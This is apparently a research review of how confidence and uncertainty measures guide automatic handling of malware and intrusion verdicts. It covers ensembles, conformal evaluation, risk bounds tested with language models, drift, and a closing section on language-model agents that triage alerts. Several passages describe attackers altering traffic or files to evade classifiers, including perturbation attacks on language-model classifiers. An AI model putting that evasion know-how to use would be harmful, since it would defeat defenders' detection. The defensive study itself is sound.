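A malware probability of 0.5 can arise in two ways. One is that some harmless and malicious programs have nearly identical features, for instance because the same packing tool has disguised them. If half of such files in the training data were malicious, 0.5 is the right answer, and more examples would not change it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or uncertainty from noisy data. The other is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that arises when the training data contained too few similar files for the classifier to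 learn whether they are malicious. Yumlembam and colleagues give the example of a ransomware variant with a new disguise, which a classifier rates as 55% likely to be benign.

An analyst can resolve uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and the benefit lasts because the analyst's label can go into the next round of training. An analyst can also resolve some noise. Although noise is usually described as irreducible, Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division between noise and lack of knowledge depends on the chosen features and model. An analyst who runs a packed program sees behaviour that the classifier's features leave out, and can often reach a verdict on that file. But the label won't help the classifier with the next packed file, which will look the same to it, unless someone also adds new features. Analysts can't resolve all noise, since a remote-control tool may be legitimate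 on one machine and part of an intrusion on another.

It can be hard to tell which kind of uncertainty caused an error. In Santillana's tests on CICIDS2017, a network trained without port scans ranked them below ordinary traffic more often than above it. The paper attributes this to the features, in which a single connection from a port scan looks like one from a harmless program. But after labelled examples of the missing attacks were added back to the training data, port scans scored higher than harmless traffic 99.1% of the time, so in that collection, at least, the main problem was a lack of examples. The network's confidence remained a poor warning, since it still abstained on none of the left-out attacks.

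### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Training tends to make them agree on files similar to the training data, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement may be a sign that they haven't learned enough to classify a file reliably.

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which is 0 for a certain verdict and 1 bit for an even split:

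H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average probability. Expected entropy, the average of the members' own entropies, represents noise. Subtracting expected entropy from total uncertainty gives the members' disagreement, which represents lack of knowledge.

| Members' malware probabilities | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
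|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half 0.01, half 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| All 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The average probability is 0.5 in each of the top three rows, so they can't be distinguished by that score alone. When every member of the ensemble gives 0.5, all the predictions indicate that the file is ambiguous. The average is also 0.5 when half the members give 0.01 and half give 0.99, but then each prediction is confident and the ensemble as a whole favors neither verdict.

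The disagreement score is less convincing when half the members give 0.3 and half give 0.7. The two halves reach opposite verdicts, yet the score is only 0.12. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as a known criticism that members with vague but different predictions produce a low score. An alternative is to compare the members' predictions in pairs using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This responds more strongly to disagreement, but one member with a probability near zero can dominate the result.

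No formula helps if every ensemble member makes the same mistake. If they all give a malicious file a 0.01 probability of being malware, every column of the table is close to zero. This can happen when malware imitates ordinary software in the features that all the members use.

A team that wants to prevent errors today has reason to review files with high total entropy, whatever causes it. Disagreement is better for choosing files to add to the training data, because total entropy is also high for noisy files that the classifier can't learn from.

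An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns from adding more. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off, but the predictions tend to be too similar to reveal much disagreement. Yumlembam and colleagues also tried PriorNet, a single network trained to estimate the uncertainty caused by gaps in what it has learned. It did worse than the ensemble on unfamiliar malware collections, and they suspect that it needs better examples of unfamiliar files during training.

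### Conformal evaluation

Conformal evaluation checks how unusual a file is compared with past files of the class that the classifier predicts for it. The version in *Transcending Transcend* has three steps:

1. Give the new file and a set of past files a nonconformity score, which is higher for files less typical of the class. One option is the distance from the average file in the class.
2. Calculate the p-value, the share of past files in the class with a nonconformity score at least as high as the new file's.
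3. Accept the verdict if the p-value reaches the threshold for that class. Otherwise reject it and send the file for review.

Suppose a classifier labels a file benign, and the operator has 100 past benign files for comparison. Of these, 3 are at least as unusual as the new file, so p = 3/100 = 0.03. The system rejects the verdict because 0.03 is below the 0.10 threshold for benign verdicts. If the threshold for malicious verdicts were 0.02, the system would accept a malicious verdict with the same p-value.

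The p-value measures how typical the file is of a class, not the probability that the verdict is right. A p-value of 0.03 means that the file would be an unusual member of that class. It might be an unusual member of the other class too, but an ordinary classifier's probabilities can't show this because they must add up to 1.

*Transcending Transcend* sets the thresholds by trying random combinations on labelled past files and keeping the one that performs best on accepted verdicts. The search needs a limit on rejections, because otherwise a system could score very well by accepting only a few easy files.

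The original method, Transcend, retrained the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time in the later study's main experiment. Setting aside one group of files for comparison cut that to 11.5 hours, but made the result depend on which group was chosen. Repeating the procedure with different groups and using a majority vote took 36.6 hours.

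A threshold of 0.10 also produces a heavy workload. Even if nothing about the files has changed, about a tenth of harmless files will have p-values below it. In the earlier stream of a million files a day, that means roughly 100,000 rejections a day. To cut this to 100, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.0001 and at least 10,000 past harmless files, since p-values computed from only 100 files come in steps of 0.01.

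The nonconformity score largely determines which errors the method can catch. If the score is the classifier's probability with the sign reversed, the p-values rank files within each class exactly as the probability does, so the method amounts to a separate confidence threshold for each class. Such thresholds can still be useful, because a confidence that seems high may be unusually low for its class. The LockBit variant described earlier got a benign verdict with 99.2% confidence, which would be unusually low if nearly all harmless files scored above 99.9%. But these thresholds cannot catch malware that the classifier rates as more likely to be harmless than most harmless files.

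Yumlembam and colleagues use the ensemble entropies as nonconformity scores, so a file counts as unusual when the ensemble is uncertain about it. Tests on malware from later years and other sources show how much the choice of score matters.

### A bound on wrong automatic decisions

Conformal evaluation uses p-values from an older method, conformal prediction, but does not bound the error rate among accepted verdicts. Conformal prediction produces a set of labels rather than a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a probability the operator chooses in advance.

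*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, August 2026) used such sets to decide which intrusion alerts to handle automatically. The system had to match each alert to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use. The nonconformity score of a technique was 1 minus its probability, after the probabilities of the attack types were rescaled to add up to 1.

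The operator chooses a target α, such as 5%, and collects n past alerts with known techniques. The scores of the true techniques are sorted in ascending order, and the threshold q is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 200 alerts and a 5% target, that is the 191st score. For a new alert, the system keeps every technique with a score of q or less. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it; otherwise, an analyst takes over.

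Suppose q is 0.30, so a technique needs a probability of at least 0.70 to qualify. An alert with technique probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 has one qualifying technique and is handled automatically. An alert with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 has none, so it goes to an analyst.

The proof assumes that past and future alerts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The true technique's score for a new alert is then equally likely to take any of the 201 positions when ranked with the 200 old scores. It lies above the 191st old score in only 10 of those positions, a probability just under 5%. An automatic decision can be wrong only if the true technique is missing from the set, so the chance that a new alert gets a wrong automatic decision is also at most 5%. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated.

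Li tested the rule with six language models on three public intrusion datasets, at four risk targets. The models assigned probabilities to the attack types from a description of each network connection, without special training. Of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and target, 65 (90.3%) kept the risk at or below the target in all five random splits of the data.

| Target | Average risk | Alerts handled automatically and correctly | Configurations that passed |
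|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 70.4% | 17 of 18 |
| 5% | 1.5% | 83.4% | 16 of 18 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 81.3% | 16 of 18 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 16 of 18 |

Correct automation peaks at the 5% error target and then falls, although a looser target should allow more automation. It falls because a looser target raises the probability a technique needs to enter the set, so more alerts have an empty set and go to an analyst. At the 20% target, the rule sent 22% of one model's alerts to analysts and made no mistakes on the rest. Yet that model was wrong on only 3.3% of all alerts, so handling every alert automatically would also have met the target.

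For the same model at the 1% target, an ordinary confidence threshold chosen on the same past alerts performed as well as the conformal rule. The conformal method provided a guarantee but did not improve accuracy in that comparison.

The tasks were also fairly easy. Each collection had only two or three attack types, while ATT&CK lists over 600 techniques. The HIKARI-2021 collection had only 26 alerts left for testing after 200 were used to set the threshold.

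Exchangeability is a strong assumption in security because attackers change their methods. As a partial check, Li set thresholds on one collection and applied them to another. The risk stayed below 5% in all eight tests, but the share of alerts handled automatically and correctly ranged from 4.3% to 100%.

### How a system can meet the bound without being useful

The bound covers wrong automatic decisions as a share of all alerts, including those that go to analysts. A system that automates nothing makes no wrong automatic decisions, so it meets any target. Li expresses this as a product:

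risk over all alerts = action rate × error rate among automatic decisions

The action rate, also called coverage, is the share of alerts the system handles automatically. If wrong automatic decisions are limited to 1% of all alerts, the system may make 10 of them in 1,000 alerts. At an action rate of 10%, it automates 100 alerts, and those 10 errors are 10% of its automatic decisions. If it automates only 10 alerts, all 10 decisions could be wrong and still be within the limit.

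Something close to this happened when Gemma-2 9B classified alerts from the RT-IoT2022 dataset at the 5% target. It automated only 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. Its risk over all alerts was still only 3.6%, which is within the target, so an operator who saw only that figure would think the system was safe.

An early version of the analysis also reported that LightGBM, a decision-tree model, automated no verdicts. Li retrained the model 20 times, could not reproduce the result and withdrew the claim.

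Li therefore requires a minimum action rate, ρ, as well as a maximum risk, α. A system that meets both handles at least ρ − α of all alerts automatically and correctly, and at most α/ρ of its automatic decisions are wrong. With a maximum risk of 5% and a minimum action rate of 80%, at least 75% of alerts get a correct automatic decision, and at most 6.25% of automatic decisions are wrong.

The operator must also show that the action rate will hold for future alerts. Li measures it on a separate sample and subtracts a margin for chance, which is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,288 alerts and 21 points for a sample of 26. With a minimum action rate of 50%, 16 of the 18 configurations passed at the 5% risk target. The other two, including Gemma-2 on RT-IoT2022, could not have passed with any threshold and needed either a looser risk target or a better classifier.

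A system can also appear safer by giving less specific answers. If it confuses two kinds of denial-of-service attack, the error doesn't show up in a report that labels both "denial of service". Li proves that under such a bound, every classifier error becomes a wrong automatic decision, goes to an analyst, or is hidden by a broader label. In a test with real attack subtypes, broader labels hid only about 2 errors per 100,000 alerts.

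All the alerts in these experiments were real attacks. An error meant choosing the wrong attack technique, so the results don't measure how often the system would close an attack as harmless. Requiring a minimum action rate would not prevent that mistake either. In the million-file stream, where only 0.1% of files are malicious, a system that cleared every file would have an action rate of 100% and still meet a 1% risk bound.

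To limit false clearances, the operator needs a separate bound for malicious files. Conformal prediction can provide one by setting each class's threshold using only past examples of that class. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026), label sets built with a single threshold contained the right answer about 95% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for one rare attack type. Separate thresholds raised the lowest figure for any class in that dataset to 98%.

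A 1% bound on falsely cleared malware requires at least 99 past malicious files, which is a modest number. It also requires future malware to be exchangeable with those files, which is harder to satisfy.

### When attackers alter their traffic

Attackers can deliberately break exchangeability by varying features of their network traffic that they control, such as the number of packets they send, to mislead a classifier. In the September paper, Li made random changes to such features and tested whether label sets meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time still did. The table gives results for one language model, LLaMA3-8B, at the smaller of two sizes of change.

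| Collection | Right label in set, threshold from unaltered traffic | Right label in set, threshold from altered traffic | Right label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% | 32.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% |

Li proves that setting the threshold on altered traffic restores the 95% guarantee, provided that the attacker's changes come from the same random process as the operator's. The proof does not limit the size of the label sets. The guarantee held on CIC-IDS-2018, but the average set contained 4.2 of the 5 possible labels, or 4.5 with larger changes. Since the system escalates every case without exactly one label, it must have sent at least 80% of cases to analysts, or 88% with larger changes. On HIKARI-2021, where the model still usually ranked the right label first, most sets contained a single label.

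A real attacker is unlikely to choose changes at random. For attackers who choose deliberately, Li proves a weaker bound, under which the guarantee falls by no more than the distance between the distributions of scores in calibration and in use. An operator can't know this distance in advance, and Li could only infer a minimum for it after an attack succeeded. In the strongest test on CIC-IDS-2018, the attacker tried 20 changes to each connection, checked the model's score each time and kept the most damaging change. The share of sets containing the right label fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to 76–79% for Qwen3-8B.

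The paper's strongest result applies to a classifier that uses only features the attacker cannot affect. Altering the traffic then does not change the classifier's input, so the label set stays the same however much the attacker knows. On RT-IoT2022, none of 180 attempts changed the input. When the classifier used all features, the same attack reduced the share of label sets containing the right label from about 95% to less than 1%.

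The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points. It also depends on finding every feature that the attacker can influence, including indirect ones such as a packet rate calculated from a packet count. Li's procedure searches for these by making random changes and recording which other features change. The proof holds only if the resulting list of safe features is correct, and the procedure can miss a connection that none of its trials trigger.

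## What tests on malware collections show

Researchers can test all of these methods on files whose labels they know. They train a classifier on part of a collection, set the thresholds, let the system sort the remaining files, and count the wrong verdicts it accepts. The results depend heavily on how they divide the collection. With a random split, the test files come from the same months as the training files and contain little that is new. Training on older files and testing on later ones, or training on one collection and testing on another, gives a better idea of how reliable the confidence scores will be in use.

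### Thresholds chosen in advance

An operator has to fix the blocking threshold before the files arrive. In 2021, *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* pointed out that malware researchers usually chose the threshold after running a classifier on the test files. They picked the one that gave the desired false-positive rate on those same files and reported the recall at that threshold. An operator can't do this because it requires labels for files that haven't arrived yet.

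The paper instead chose each threshold on a separate set of labelled files and then counted the false positives on the test files. For some classifiers, recall differed by more than 30% between the two procedures, and the gap generally widened as the false-positive rate fell. Low rates are hard to estimate because they depend on very few files. If an operator aims for one false positive in 100,000 and sets the threshold using 100,000 harmless files, the threshold depends on the one or two files with the highest scores.

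The paper used thresholds set in advance to test two ensembles on SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos. Each ensemble averaged the scores of five models that differed only in their random starting points. The test files included 1.36 million malicious and 2.83 million harmless ones.

| Target false-positive rate | Neural networks: recall | Neural networks: actual rate | Decision trees: recall | Decision trees: actual rate |
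|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 0.87% | 80.6% | 1.18% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 0.097% | 52.6% | 0.149% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 0.0089% | 23.0% | 0.0043% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 0.0004% | 9.9% | 0.0004% |

In the paper's main result, averaging neural networks raised recall from an expected 0.69 to 0.80 at an actual false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. In the earlier stream of a million files a day, a system with these rates would catch 800 of the 1,000 malicious files and flag about ten harmless ones, so about 99% of its detections would be right. The other 200 malicious files would get through unless something else caught them.

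The table's strictest row, the 0.001% target, depends on very little data, since the neural networks flagged only 12 harmless files. According to the paper, a recall figure is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files multiplied by the target rate is below 100. Here the product is 42, so even this test was too small by that rule.

Most of the improvement also came from averaging the scores, which makes the classifier itself better, and very little from measuring uncertainty. Using each file's uncertainty to adjust its score raised the neural networks' recall at the strictest target only from 80.2% to 80.5%. The adjustment helped the decision trees more at the 0.1% target, lowering the actual rate from 0.149% to 0.097% without reducing recall.

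A threshold can become inaccurate within months. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020, to train a decision-tree classifier on the first three months and test it on the following eleven. The classifier continued to rank files well. In every test month, a randomly chosen malicious file had at least a 99.86% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% of them in one month and 0.62% in another. At the higher rate, the million-file stream would produce about 6,200 false positives a day instead of about 1,000.

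The share of each month's malware that came from new families also rose, from 1.3% to 18%. The classifier detected 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from families in its training data. When Canale retrained the classifier every month, overall recall stayed between 96% and 99.5%.

### Four years of Android apps

*Transcending Transcend* tested conformal evaluation, which checks how unusual a file is for its predicted class, on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The classifier was Drebin, which records whether an app has certain features, such as particular permissions or web addresses, and adds up the evidence from each. The researchers used apps from 2014 to train Drebin and set the thresholds for accepting its verdicts, then tested both on apps from the next 48 months without retraining.

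An earlier test of the method imitated drift by combining two different collections. By one measure, its training and test malware differed more than three times as much as they did in the new collection, which probably made the unfamiliar apps easier to spot.

Without rejection, Drebin's verdicts became worse than random in less than a year. The table compares three versions of conformal evaluation with a simple threshold on the classifier's probability, using the same training and calibration data for each pair. It gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the 48 months. The unfiltered scores differ slightly between the two methods.

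| Calibration data | All verdicts, conformal test | Accepted by conformal p-value | All verdicts, probability test | Accepted by raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.455 | 0.532 |
| Ten groups, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.456 | 0.531 |
| One group | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.405 | 0.388 |

The majority-vote version, which the paper calls cross-conformal, did best. Its accepted verdicts had an average F1 score of 0.950, compared with 0.532 for those accepted by raw probability. With a single calibration group, the verdicts accepted by raw probability were slightly worse than the full set.

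Raw probability failed because it sent the wrong files to review. The verdicts it rejected had an F1 score of about 0.41, not far below the 0.455 for all verdicts, so they included a lot of malware that the classifier had correctly identified. Many of the classifier's misses were still handled automatically. A linear classifier like Drebin can confidently label new malware harmless if the app lacks the features used to detect older malware and has many that are common in harmless apps. The share of malware rejected tracked the classifier's decline under conformal evaluation, but not under raw probability.

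Conformal evaluation can outperform a probability threshold without any new information about the file. In a second test, on Windows files from 2017, the researchers calculated the p-values from the classifier's own probabilities. They trained on the first five months and tested on the rest, and the p-values still did better than a threshold on the same probabilities. When unfamiliar malware surged in one month, the conformal method rejected more files and made no additional errors, but the probability threshold failed to handle the surge.

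Raw probability worked much better on PDF documents than on the Android apps, although it still rejected too few wrong verdicts. The PDFs were collected over five weeks in 2012 and changed little during the test. A raw score can therefore be a reasonable guide while incoming files resemble the training data, but an operator who relies on it needs some other way to notice when the files have changed.

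Conformal evaluation rejected an average of 26.45 of the Android apps a day, well within the 80 reviews a day often quoted for an average company. But the collection averaged only about 138 apps a day over the test period, so the method rejected nearly a fifth of them. At the same rate, it would reject about 190,000 of a million files a day.

It is also unclear how many of those reviews were necessary. For two of the three conformal versions, the rejected verdicts had an F1 score of zero in every month, and the paper concludes that all of them would have been wrong. But the score shows only that the classifier missed every piece of malware among the rejected apps. F1 ignores harmless apps correctly labelled harmless, so analysts might also have had to review any number of those.

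Two rival methods did worse over the first two years of the test period. CP-Reject, which uses conformal prediction to decide which verdicts to reject, had similar F1 scores for accepted and rejected verdicts, so it failed to separate good verdicts from bad ones. *Transcending Transcend* attributes this to the assumption of exchangeability, which drift violates. DroidEvolver compares new apps with a small store of earlier ones and uses its own verdicts as labels for retraining. It rejected more correct verdicts than it kept, and its performance collapsed in the last four months as it retrained on its own errors. In a system like that, a false acceptance does harm when the verdict takes effect and again when it becomes training data.

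### Confidence with monthly retraining

Many operators would update a classifier within four years. *AURORA* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested four Android classifiers with monthly retraining. It used the apps from *Transcending Transcend* and two other collections, which together cover 2012 to 2021. Each classifier trained on the first year of data, then received labels for 50 to 400 new apps a month.

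The researchers used a risk-coverage curve to test whether wrong verdicts had lower confidence than right ones, regardless of the threshold an operator might choose. To draw the curve, they sorted the verdicts from most to least confident, accepted them one at a time, and recalculated the error rate among the accepted verdicts at each step. The curve plots this error rate, called the risk, against coverage, which is the share of verdicts accepted. A good curve starts near zero and rises only as the doubtful verdicts are accepted. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

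For example, suppose two classifiers each give ten verdicts and get two wrong. If the first classifier's errors are its least confident verdicts, its error rate is zero up to 80% coverage, 11% at 90% and 20% at full coverage, for an average of 0.03. If the second's errors are its most confident verdicts, its error rate starts at 100% and falls to 20%, for an average of 0.49. Both classifiers are 80% accurate, but only the first is suitable for automatic handling.

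Herzog and colleagues found that confidence was no more reliable in newer designs. CADE is a neural network designed to recognise drift by learning which apps belong together. Among its most confident verdicts, the error rate was about 40% on the apps from *Transcending Transcend*, and 12% and 6% on the other two collections. CADE also gives each app a separate score for unfamiliarity, which was a better guide than its probability but still erratic.

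The two simplest classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin, did best. DeepDrebin is an ordinary neural network that uses the same features as Drebin. With 50 new labels a month, its error rate stayed near zero at most levels of coverage on two collections. On the third and hardest collection, with apps from 2019 to 2021, a version of Drebin trained on a sample of the first year's data made almost no errors until it accepted about 60% of verdicts.

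A classifier with more accurate verdicts can still have less reliable confidence. On the hardest collection, the newer design HCC had an F1 score of 75% with 50 labels a month, compared with 69% for DeepDrebin. An operator who chose between them on F1 alone would have picked HCC without learning which classifier's confidence was the better guide to its errors.

Rejecting the least confident verdicts could lower even Drebin's F1 score. It fell by about 40% in one month when Herzog and colleagues simulated a quota of 400 rejections a month. One possible explanation is that the risk-coverage curve counts errors on all apps, and most apps are harmless. In the collection from *Transcending Transcend*, a classifier that called every app harmless would be wrong only 10% of the time. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate at 60% coverage because it is confident about harmless apps, while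 it is less confident about most of the malware it catches. Rejecting its least confident verdicts then removes correct detections and leaves the malware that it confidently called harmless.

The same reasoning may explain why Drebin's confidence looks poor in *Transcending Transcend* and good in *AURORA*. *Transcending Transcend* used F1, which depends on how well the classifier detects malware, while *AURORA* used an error rate dominated by harmless apps. Monthly retraining probably also improved the *AURORA* result, since it gave the classifier examples of new malware. Neither study separates the effect of the measure from the effect of retraining, so the good result in *AURORA* does not show that monthly labels are enough to make automatic handling safe.

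### Packed files

The files a classifier receives can also change suddenly, for instance when one trained on ordinary programs is given packed ones. Yumlembam and colleagues trained a decision-tree model and an ensemble of ten neural networks on EMBER, then tested them on the UCSB collection of 109,030 harmless and 232,415 malicious files, most of them packed. Accuracy fell to about 72%.

The researchers compared two versions of conformal evaluation. The first used the classifier's probability to judge how unusual a file was and had an incorrect acceptance rate of 22.8%. The second used the ensemble's uncertainty and had a rate of 16%, about 30% lower. These rates are presumably shares of the wrong verdicts, since the paper defines its other rates as shares of either the correct or the wrong verdicts. On that reading, about 278 of every 1,000 verdicts on the packed files were wrong, and the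 first version accepted about 63 of them, while the second accepted about 45.

A system can lower its rate of incorrect acceptance by rejecting more verdicts, so that rate means little without the share of correct verdicts the system still accepts. The paper's abstract describes that share as "competitive" but gives no figure. The paper's results for EMBER's own test files, which came from a random split, show the trade-off more clearly. The combined classifier got 308,504 verdicts right and 1,496 wrong. A simple threshold on its calibrated probability accepted 91.1% of the correct verdicts and 6.4% of the wrong ones.

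That threshold sent 1,400 wrong verdicts to review along with 27,478 correct ones, so an analyst would find about one error in every 21 files. The review may still be worthwhile, since a miss can cost hundreds of times as much as a review.

Conformal evaluation did slightly worse than the simple threshold on these files when both used the combined classifier's calibrated probability. It accepted 88.6% of correct verdicts and 7.1% of wrong ones. Thresholds on the ensemble's uncertainty accepted at least 15.6% of wrong verdicts, more than twice the share that the probability threshold accepted.

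The gap was larger when the researchers trained and tested on different parts of the packed collection. There, conformal evaluation using the classifier's probability accepted about 62% of correct verdicts, compared with 87% for the simple threshold, and it accepted more wrong ones.

The ensemble's uncertainty was therefore most useful when the files changed most. The classifier trained on EMBER was still 99.23% accurate on BODMAS, whose files were at least seven months newer than any in EMBER. Conformal evaluation with ordinary probability accepted the fewest wrong verdicts on BODMAS. An operator has to choose a method before knowing how files will change, and a method tuned on familiar files may be the wrong choice for packed ones.

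Yumlembam and colleagues set their thresholds by balancing the percentage of correct verdicts accepted against the percentage of wrong verdicts rejected. EMBER had about 206 correct verdicts for every wrong one, so near the balance point, this rule treats one more accepted error as about as bad as 206 unnecessary reviews. It gives misses and false blocks the same weight, whereas the worked example in the section on costs valued a miss at 500 reviews and a false block at 20. With those values, the rule would send too few apparent clearances and too many apparent detections to review.

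### Harmless software with a near-certain malware score

Canale found a kind of error that a higher confidence threshold does little to prevent. The test used 184,103 Windows files, with malware from SOREL-20M and harmless programs built with several toolchains. A toolchain, the compilers and other tools that turn a programmer's code into a finished program, leaves recognisable patterns in the file.

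MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes, caught 99.92% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when its training data included harmless programs from every toolchain. Canale then left Microsoft's toolchain out of the training data. The harmless programs built with it included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell, which are common. MalConv gave 18% of these programs a malware score above 0.999.

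| Share of harmless files flagged | Toolchains in the training data | Toolchain left out |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 | 0.09% | 29.9% |
| Score above 0.999 | not reported | 18% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 would remove only about 40% of these false positives. Raising it further would not solve the problem, because many harmless files scored higher than the malware. MalConv would have caught no malware at a threshold high enough to flag no more than 1% of the harmless files.

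If 1% of the harmless files in the million-file stream came from such a toolchain, a system that blocked everything above 0.999 would wrongly block about 1,800 of them a day, nearly twice the number of malicious files in the stream. No analyst would review these blocks before they took effect, because the system blocks files with such high scores automatically.

MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the toolchains of the harmless training files instead of signs of harmful behaviour. A version of the model that read whole files did no better. Canale found similar shortcuts on other operating systems. On Linux, 61% of harmless programs but only 0.85% of malware used a particular file layout. On macOS, a model that read file headers ranked files almost perfectly in validation, but did little better than chance when the malware no longer had the same format.

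A decision-tree model that used structural features, such as imported functions, kept a recall of 99.2% on the unfamiliar toolchain. If an operator had run both models and sent their disagreements to review, many of MalConv's confident errors would have gone to an analyst. The copies in an ensemble of MalConv models might all have shared the shortcut, although Canale did not test this.

Canale recommends keeping a structural model alongside one that reads raw bytes, and monitoring how many alerts a threshold produces. An operator can measure the alert rate without knowing which files are malicious, and on a busy network would notice a sudden rise from 0.09% to 29.9% within hours. A rise in confident false clearances would be much harder to see, because malware is rare and each miss adds only one file to a very large number of benign verdicts.

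### What the labels can establish

Every result so far depends on labels assigned before the experiment, often with the help of antivirus scans. In the Windows test from *Transcending Transcend*, a file counted as malicious only if at least 40 of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it, while five were enough for PDF documents. The threshold of 40 gives reliable labels but leaves out malware that only a few scanners recognise. Those files are probably also the hardest for a classifier, so the measured error rate probably understates the errors on new or well-disguised malware.

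Labels can also hide false clearances. If no scanner ever recognises a piece of malware, the collection may list it as harmless. A test then counts clearing it as correct and flagging it as a false positive. Tests on the collection can't show how often this happens. An operator can reduce the problem by waiting longer before assigning labels, as Miller and colleagues did in their simulation of analyst reviews, but a later scan only finds malware that somebody has discovered in the meantime.

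Retrospective labels are more useful for comparing methods. If two rules sort the same files and one accepts far fewer known errors at the same coverage, mistakes in the labels are unlikely to explain the difference. The labels can also show that a method fails, as with MalConv's scores for PowerShell and .NET files, since there is little doubt that those programs are legitimate. A good result is harder to apply elsewhere because it covers only the kinds of change included in the test.

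Malware is far more common in these collections than on most machines, which also limits how well the error rates predict performance in practice. *Transcending Transcend* found no authoritative figure for the share of malware among Windows or PDF files, so it kept the proportions of the original collections. Uneven collection can also distort trends over time. The paper suggests that the sudden drop in performance in the last three months of its Android test reflects a shortage of apps from those months.

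Yumlembam and colleagues divided EMBER at random because some of their collections lacked precise dates, so their classifier may have trained on files newer than some of those it was tested on. Herzog and colleagues kept their apps in chronological order, but they gave the classifier correct labels for the apps selected in each monthly cycle. In practice, some of those labels would arrive late or be wrong. The tests of rejection also don't account for analysts' mistakes, since a wrong verdict counts as prevented once the system sends it to review.

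### Malware altered to avoid detection

Attackers can alter a malicious file until it gets a harmless verdict from a classifier. Labels are less of a problem in tests of these attacks, because researchers start with known malware. Whether automatic handling accepts the altered file depends on the classifier's confidence, since a low-confidence verdict would send the file to an analyst.

Whether a confidence check catches malware altered to evade detection depends partly on the attacker's aim. An attacker who stops altering a file as soon as the verdict changes will often leave it close to the decision boundary, where even a simple confidence threshold may catch it. The threshold is unlikely to catch a file that the attacker keeps altering until the classifier is confident it is benign. An attacker who knows how the system measures uncertainty can also try to keep that measure low.

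Li and colleagues concluded in 2021 that uncertainty estimates helped when Android apps changed naturally over time but could not cope with deliberate evasion, and that such attacks could make calibration useless. Yumlembam and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that uncertainty can help to detect altered Android malware.

Bayesian detectors, like ensembles, treat disagreement among several versions of a model as a sign of uncertainty. Yumlembam and colleagues report that Doan and colleagues showed these detectors can recognise altered malware without having trained on examples of it. That would be valuable, because a defender can't collect examples of every possible change. But a detector that succeeds against one set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who also tries to make the versions agree.

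Canale's more recent test measured how often altered malware escaped MalConv, but did not examine whether uncertainty would have flagged it. Most published attacks succeeded with at most 1% of files. An attacker with full access to the model's internals evaded detection with 2.6% of files after small changes and 16.8% after larger ones. Few outsiders would have such access, but the result shows that the low success rate of published attacks is not an upper limit.

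Training on altered files may not help with other kinds of unfamiliar malware. To train PriorNet, their single-network alternative to the ensemble, Yumlembam and colleagues used artificially altered examples that lay close to the boundary between malicious and harmless. Packed programs may differ from the training data in other ways, which may be why PriorNet did worse on unfamiliar collections.

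## What replays and simulations show about language-model agents that close alerts

A malware classifier gives a verdict on the features it receives, while a language-model agent can look for more evidence first. The agent is a language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools such as a search of an organisation's logs. Security teams are starting to use these agents to sort intrusion alerts. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert and the system closes it, that is a false clearance. Researchers test the agents on recorded or simulated attacks, where they know which alerts should stay open.

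### From alert to closure

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an agent that works in four steps:

1. The model receives the alert and an overview of the logs from the same half hour, and chooses which searches to run.
2. An ordinary program runs the searches.
3. The model summarises the results and states a confidence between 0 and 1.
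4. The model reads the summary and gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searches.

The test alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". In one run, the searches found 286 failed log-ins to a single account, and the model gave a verdict of malicious with a confidence of 0.9.

Four models never labelled the attack malicious when they had only the alert and the overview, but did so in 81% to 100% of runs with searches. On harmless logs, GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, which would have sent every false alarm to an analyst. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each model 100 times on one attack and one quiet period, so these percentages measure how consistent the models were on two cases.

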